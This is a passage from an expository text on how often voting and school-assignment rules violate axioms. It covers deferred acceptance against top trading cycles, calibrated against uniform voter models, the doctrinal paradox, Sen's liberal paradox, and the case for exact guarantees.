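|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Its average score is at least as high | With equal weights: H, F, G |
| α-maxmin | α × its best score + (1 − α) × its worst is at least as high | α = 0: F, then G and H tied; α = ½: F, H, G |
| Max-and-min | Its best and its worst scores are both at least as high | F, H, G |
| Point-wise | Its score is at least as high under every distribution | F above G; H not comparable |
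| Min-vs-max | Its worst score is at least as high as the other's best | No two comparable |

With α = 0, α-maxmin uses only the worst case, as Xia's adversary does. The weighted average and α-maxmin rank every pair of rules, but require a choice of weights or of α. The point-wise criterion requires neither but leaves some pairs unranked.

Min-vs-max is too strict to be very useful, because it may fail to rank two rules even when one is better by inclusion. It doesn't even rank F as high as itself, because F's worst score, 1.6, is below its best, 2.4. The other criteria never contradict a comparison by inclusion.

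### Deferred acceptance against top trading cycles

Bardier illustrates the score with a policy maker choosing among deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and immediate acceptance based on efficiency, stability and strategy-proofness. He gives no figures, so the next table uses figures from the market with three students and three schools. In the table, strategy-proofness holds at a profile if no student can gain by lying.

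| Axioms that hold | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles | Immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 208 | 192 | 164 |
| Only stability and strategy-proofness | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only efficiency and strategy-proofness | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Only efficiency and stability | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Only efficiency | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Average number of axioms** | **2.96** | **2.89** | **2.57** |

Immediate acceptance violates strategy-proofness at every profile where it violates stability, because a student with justified envy at a school could have got in by ranking it first.

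For markets of any size, let *p* be the probability that deferred acceptance is efficient and *q* the probability that top trading cycles is stable. Both rules are always strategy-proof, so their scores are:

- deferred acceptance: *p* × value(all three) + (1 − *p*) × value(stability and strategy-proofness)
- top trading cycles: *q* × value(all three) + (1 − *q*) × value(efficiency and strategy-proofness)

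If the designer values the two pairs equally, and all three axioms more than either pair, the rule with the higher probability of satisfying all three is better. A theorem of Gale and Shapley settles the comparison without data on students' preferences. It shows that no stable assignment is better for any student than the one from deferred acceptance. Top trading cycles always produces an efficient assignment, so if that assignment is also stable, it is the same as the one from deferred acceptance, and deferred acceptance is efficient at that profile too.

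Therefore *q* cannot exceed *p* under any distribution. With equal values, deferred acceptance never scores lower, and even the point-wise criterion ranks it at least as high. The same argument applies to any other rule that is always efficient and strategy-proof.

Top trading cycles can score higher only if the designer would rather lose stability than efficiency. It does so when (1 − *p*) times the loss in value from giving up efficiency exceeds (1 − *q*) times the loss from giving up stability. In the three-student market, this requires inefficiency to be more than three times as bad as instability.

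The argument that *q* cannot exceed *p* assumes that schools rank students strictly. In practice, many students have equal priority and a lottery breaks the ties. Suppose school *a* in the three-student market ranks students 2 and 3 equally. In all 24 violations under top trading cycles, student 3 envies student 2 at school *a*, so none would breach a real priority and *q* would be 100 per cent. Deferred acceptance would still be inefficient at 8 profiles when the lottery favours student 3 and at none when it favours student 2, so *p* would average 98.1 per cent. Top trading cycles would then score higher under equal values. Which rule scores higher therefore depends on whether the designer counts a student's place in a lottery as a right.

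In very large markets, the probabilities may be of little help in choosing a rule. In the random markets that Ortega and colleagues studied, *p* tends to zero as the number of students grows, and so does *q*, which cannot be larger than *p*. Each rule's score then approaches the value the designer had already assigned to the pair of axioms it guarantees. If all schools rank students in the same order, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the rules produce the same assignment. Estimating the probabilities is therefore most useful between these extremes.

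The score also treats an assignment with one violation the same as an assignment with thousands. In New Orleans, a serial dictatorship produced nearly six times as many instances of justified envy as top trading cycles. Both rules are efficient and strategy-proof, and neither is likely ever to be stable there, so they would get almost the same score. Although the difference between them is clear in a district the size of New Orleans, it disappears in large random markets, according to research reported in *Allocating Students to Schools*. *Top Trading Cycles in Large Markets* (2026) describes this tendency as the asymptotic irrelevance of priorities.

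A designer can deal with this by adding a tolerance to the axiom, such as requiring that at most 15 per cent of students have justified envy. In New Orleans, an average of 13 per cent do under top trading cycles and 18 per cent under the serial dictatorship, so this version would probably distinguish the two rules.

Without a tolerance for small violations, the score can penalise a good compromise. Yeon-Koo Che and Olivier Tercieux designed a version of deferred acceptance with a "circuit breaker", which makes the provisional assignments final whenever some student reaches a set number of applications. *Allocating Students to Schools* explains that this version can come close to both efficiency and stability in large markets where deferred acceptance remains inefficient and top trading cycles remains unstable. But it will score below both of those rules if it seldom satisfies either axiom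 exactly.

Neither version of Bardier's paper applies the score to data. In the workshop version, Bardier promised to prioritize applications at later stages, but the 2025 version contains only the illustration with schools. Anyone applying the score would first have to estimate a distribution, since a district sees only one profile of rankings a year. This is especially difficult if the district's existing rule rewards lying. In a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, about 80 per cent of participants misreported their preferences under immediate acceptance.

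## What the figures depend on, and what a guarantee adds

Bardier's score depends on a probability distribution over instances, as do nearly all the violation rates in the earlier sections. Those rates also depend on what the researcher counts, as the three rates for one small plurality election showed, and they don't measure how large each violation is. The model of preferences and the size of the group matter just as much, because changing either can move a rate from near zero to near 100%.

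### Uniform votes as a benchmark

Plassmann and Tideman (2013), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, object that researchers generally chose impartial culture and related models for mathematical convenience, so the resulting rates give no reliable information about actual elections. They cite William Gehrlein, a leading user of these models, who wrote in 2006 that none of the studies he had reviewed suggested that the models reflect reality.

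Plassmann and Tideman had already tested twelve models against ranked ballots from elections and surveys in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012), and a spatial model fitted far better than the others. In this Euclidean model with three candidates, voters' positions follow a bell-shaped distribution over a plane. The lines halfway between each pair of candidates divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. Plassmann and Tideman then chose the model's parameters so that simulated ballots vary as much as real ones. The table compares their results for very large electorates with those under impartial anonymous culture.

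| | Impartial anonymous culture | Calibrated spatial model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majorities form a cycle | 6.25% | 0.09% |
| Borda misses the Condorcet winner | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Plurality misses the Condorcet winner | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Veto misses the Condorcet winner | 37.0% | 13.7% |

The uniform model, impartial culture, gives rates about three times as high as the calibrated model for the voting rules and about seventy times as high for cycles, but both models put the three rules in the same order. Plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner 20.9 per cent of the time under impartial culture with 25 voters, and 9.2 per cent of the time in the calibrated model with 21. Xia found a rate of 3.2 per cent in the PrefLib data, and in the earlier example an adversary who could only tilt the voters pushed it above 99.9 per cent.

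Even a model that matches the general pattern of real ballots can be wrong about how often a rare event happens. In 1993 Hal Stern fitted a model to a presidential election of the American Psychological Association. In his simulated elections with 201 voters, the Coombs rule missed the Condorcet winner 0.006 per cent of the time. Plassmann and Tideman, using a different model, report 0.5 per cent with 101 voters. Their model produces cycles in about 0.12 per cent of elections with 1,001 voters, compared with 0.7 per cent in the Electoral Reform Society's contests. It also covers only three candidates so far.

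Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, call it "extraordinarily unsurprising" that real ballots don't fit the uniform models. They defend the models mainly as a way to put an upper limit on how often failures occur. The models give no option an advantage, so pairwise votes tend to be close, and cycles occur when votes are close. If a failure is rare even then, it should be rarer still in practice. Under impartial culture, plurality elects an option that loses to every other head to head in 3.7 per cent of large elections with a Condorcet winner, while the calibrated estimate is about 0.3 per cent. They also argue that anyone can check an exact formula, and that simple models let researchers vary one feature of the electorate at a time.

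This defence works for the ordering of rules and for many failures that involve pairwise majorities, but uniform models do not give an upper bound in general. Among models in which every ranking is exactly as likely as its reverse, impartial culture gives the highest probability of a cycle in a large electorate. Cycles are far more common if voters fall into the three camps ABC, BCA and CAB. Plassmann and Tideman point out that Gehrlein and Lepelley themselves later used a variation of impartial anonymous culture and found that the chance of plurality electing the head-to-head loser ranged from 0 to 33.3 per cent. Structured preferences also raised most of the violation rates for committees. Anyone who uses a uniform model as an upper bound therefore has to justify it separately for each axiom.

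The 6.25 per cent for cycles can also be read as an average over electorates that nearly always have a cycle and electorates that almost never do, which helps to explain why the model matters so much. Suppose all voters draw their rankings independently from the same six probabilities. In a very large electorate, almost every choice of those probabilities makes a cycle either nearly certain or nearly impossible. If all choices are equally likely, one in sixteen, or 6.25 per cent, makes a cycle nearly certain.

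### Larger groups and the doctrinal paradox

Violations of participation become rarer in large electorates because one voter can change the result only when it is nearly tied. A larger electorate may not make violations rarer when several voters act together. Under Borda, a voter sometimes gets a better result by naming only a favourite instead of ranking all three candidates. In Plassmann and Tideman's simulations, a single voter could gain this way in 6.5 per cent of elections with 10 voters and 0.9 per cent with 100. When any number of voters could do it together, the rate rose from 17.3 per cent with 10 voters to 19.9 per cent with 100.

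Other conflicts depend on the balance of opinion rather than on near-ties. One is the *doctrinal paradox*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
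|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the law that all three accept. The court can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions, which makes the defendant liable, or only on the last, which makes the defendant not liable.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2001) calculates how often this happens if judges form their opinions independently. A judge can hold one of four consistent positions: yes to both questions, yes only to validity, yes only to breach, or no to both. The first column of the next table gives their probabilities in that order.

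| Probabilities of the four positions | 3 judges | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30, 25, 25, 20% | 11.3% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 49, 20, 20, 11% | 11.8% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 51, 20, 20, 9% | 12.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 55, 20, 20, 5% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 0.1% |

With three judges, the rate hardly varies between the rows. With 1,001 judges, it ranges from almost zero to almost 100 per cent, because in a large group the share of judges giving each answer comes close to the underlying probability. List proved that the probability of a contradiction tends to one if a judge is more likely than not to say yes to each question but less likely than not to say yes to both. It tends to zero if any of these three inequalities is reversed. In the third and fourth rows, moving two percentage points from "no to both" to "yes to both" changes the limit from one to zero.

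The figure can be higher here than in the uniform case, which gives 25 per cent in a large group. In that case, each of the first two questions independently has an even chance of a majority yes, but more than half the members almost never say yes to both. A slight lean towards yes on each question is enough to raise the limit to 100 per cent.

Majority judgments can lean towards contradiction simply because people are fairly good at judging. Suppose a defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and he broke it. Both are true, and each judge answers each question correctly with probability 60 per cent, independently. Each judge then has only a 36 per cent chance of saying yes to both, so a large group almost certainly gets both questions right and the liability verdict wrong. Contradictions disappear in large groups only if individual accuracy exceeds about 71 per cent, the square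 root of one half. This matters more for referendums or large assemblies than for courts, where panels are small. The result assumes independent judgments, but judges who hear the same arguments may make the same mistakes.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that a group choice cannot always respect both unanimous preferences and a small amount of individual liberty. His liberty condition requires that at least two people can each decide the group's ranking of at least one pair of options, such as two outcomes that differ only in the colour of that person's walls.

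Suppose two flatmates, Dana and Eli, can each paint their own room pink or white. Each prefers pink for their own room but cares more that the other's room is white.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dana pink, Eli white | Both white | Both pink | Dana white, Eli pink |
| Eli | Dana white, Eli pink | Both white | Both pink | Dana pink, Eli white |

1. Both flatmates prefer two white rooms to two pink ones, so unanimity ranks "both white" above "both pink".
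2. "Both pink" differs from "Dana pink, Eli white" only in Eli's room. Eli prefers pink there, so "both pink" ranks higher.
3. "Dana pink, Eli white" differs from "both white" only in Dana's room. Dana prefers pink there, so "Dana pink, Eli white" ranks higher.

The three rankings form a cycle, so each of the three options in it ranks below another. If each person cared only about their own room, there would be no conflict.

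Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, found in simulations that this problem became more common as the group grew. They placed people and 50 options at random in a square, with each person preferring nearer options. They then gave each person the right to decide one or more randomly chosen pairs of options, added all unanimous preferences, and checked for contradictions. Julian Blau had found in 1975 that only 4 of 752 possible configurations for two people and four options cause a conflict. He conjectured that the share would fall in larger groups, as one might expect because unanimity becomes rare.

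| Pairs each person decides | 3 people | 41 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 27.4% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 100% | 100% |

Unanimity became rare in larger groups. On average, three people agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of options, and 41 people agreed on fewer than four. The contradictions in larger groups arose mainly among the rights themselves. If one person decides that A ranks above B, a second that B ranks above C and a third that C ranks above A, the result is a cycle, even without any unanimous preference. Such cycles become more likely as the group grows, because each new person adds another right over the same 50 options. With 41 people and ten rights each, the rights cover a third of all pairs. Doubling the number of options reduces this share to 8 per cent, but a contradiction remains practically certain.

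These figures are good evidence about groups in which many people hold rights over one short list of options, but weaker evidence about private matters like wall colours. If 60 people each choose between two colours, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations instead of 50. If nobody's preference for their own wall colour depends on other people's walls, the rights alone can never form a cycle, because no one would reverse their own choice. Dougherty and Edward regard the right ratio of rights to pairs as an open question, one whose answer may determine how common the paradox is.

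### The case for exact axioms

Since rates vary so much with the assumptions, a designer might prefer a requirement that holds at every instance. Felsenthal (2010), in a survey of 17 voting procedures, takes this position on the most serious failures. He calls four of them cardinal sins:

- electing a candidate when every voter prefers some other candidate
- electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last
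- failing to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first
- making a winner lose because of extra support.

In his view, a procedure that can do any of these should be ruled out "regardless of the probability". Plassmann and Tideman argue instead that even a severe failure is a weak objection to a rule if it happens rarely enough.

The two approaches lead to different choices. Felsenthal rules out instant runoff because of the fourth sin. In Plassmann and Tideman's simulations of that rule, moving the winner up one place on a single ballot took a clear victory away from that candidate in 0.13 per cent of elections with 100 voters and 0.01 per cent with 1,000. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is no higher than the average. Felsenthal rejects it for the same sin, while Plassmann and Tideman rank it as one of the two best rules. The sin never occurs under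 Nanson's rule with three candidates, so a committee that always chooses among three would give up a good rule for no benefit if it followed Felsenthal.

An exact guarantee still has an advantage over a low violation rate because it needs no data on preferences. Deferred acceptance is stable for any rankings a district receives, but its inefficiency varies so much between settings that a district has to measure it.

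A guarantee is also easier to explain and check than a percentage. Felsenthal argues that people must understand how a procedure combines their votes in order to take part. A family can check a claim of stability by asking whether a school they preferred admitted anyone with lower priority, but they can't use one year's assignment to check a claim that the rule is efficient in 96 per cent of markets.

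The strongest advantage of a guarantee is that it holds even when people look for the bad instances. Rates computed from random profiles apply only if nobody chooses the profile. But a party can nominate a second candidate whom voters will place just below its first, which in the earlier Borda example turned a 55–45 defeat into a victory. Schummer's objection to tolerating a small chance of a large gain rests on the same point. Adopting a rule can also change which candidates stand and how people fill in their ballots, so data from before the change may no longer apply. Worst-distribution bounds cover part of this risk, but Xia's adversary can only shift the probabilities of voters' ballots, not fix the ballots themselves.

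### What the guarantee leaves to judgment

The main difficulty is that no rule offers every guarantee, because each has a counterexample to some axiom. Flanigan and colleagues object that checking only whether a counterexample exists hides the difference between rules that fail across large regions of profiles and rules that fail only at contrived ones. Nurmi (2020), in *The Incidence of Some Voting Paradoxes Under Domain Restrictions*, adds that testing a rule on all possible profiles can be implausible when the profiles that arise in practice nearly always have some special structure.

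A designer who has to give up one axiom must judge how much its failure matters, and that depends partly on how often it fails. *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions* notes that people often argue against rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion simply because these rules can violate participation. Fishburn and Brams had asked whether such flaws are "sufficiently rare as to cause no practical concern". In Plassmann and Tideman's figures for three candidates and 101 voters, some voter would gain by staying at home in 0.10 per cent of elections under Black's rule. Borda and plurality never have this problem, but they miss the Condorcet winner in 3.9 and 6.4 per cent of elections. Someone who chooses Borda for its guarantee therefore accepts about 39 failures of the Condorcet criterion for each participation failure avoided. Whether that is reasonable depends on the weight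 given to each axiom, and it may be if the electorate would regard a penalty for voting as intolerable.

Felsenthal makes judgments of this kind too. He concedes that the severity of a failure is largely subjective, and for failures other than the four cardinal sins, he wants likelihood to count. He prefers a rule that fails only when majorities cycle to one that fails in the same way when there is a Condorcet winner. He finally chooses Kemeny's rule over Copeland's, partly because he observes that most elections have few candidates.

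The other advantages also have limits. A rule with more guarantees may be harder to explain. Felsenthal regards Kemeny's rule as less transparent than plurality, even though plurality has one of the flaws he considers most serious. A guarantee about outcomes may also hold only for the preferences people submit. In the school-choice experiment, deferred acceptance left some students with justified envy because parents had misreported their preferences.

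People may also not take the opportunities they have. In about one in twenty elections under Black's rule with 10 voters, a voter could gain by submitting an incomplete ranking. Plassmann and Tideman expect most voters to find these odds too low to take the risk, since they would need to know almost everyone else's ballot. Their argument is convincing for isolated voters, but less so for a party that can commission polls and instruct its supporters.

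The case for a guarantee is therefore strongest for axioms whose violation someone can profit from, such as strategy-proofness, because participants have a reason to look for failures that a random sample would rarely find. Deferred acceptance can be inefficient, leaving two students who would both gain by swapping schools, but they cannot bring about the swap by lying. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that no group of students can all gain by misreporting their rankings together under this rule. Measured rates are a better guide here to how often such losses occur.
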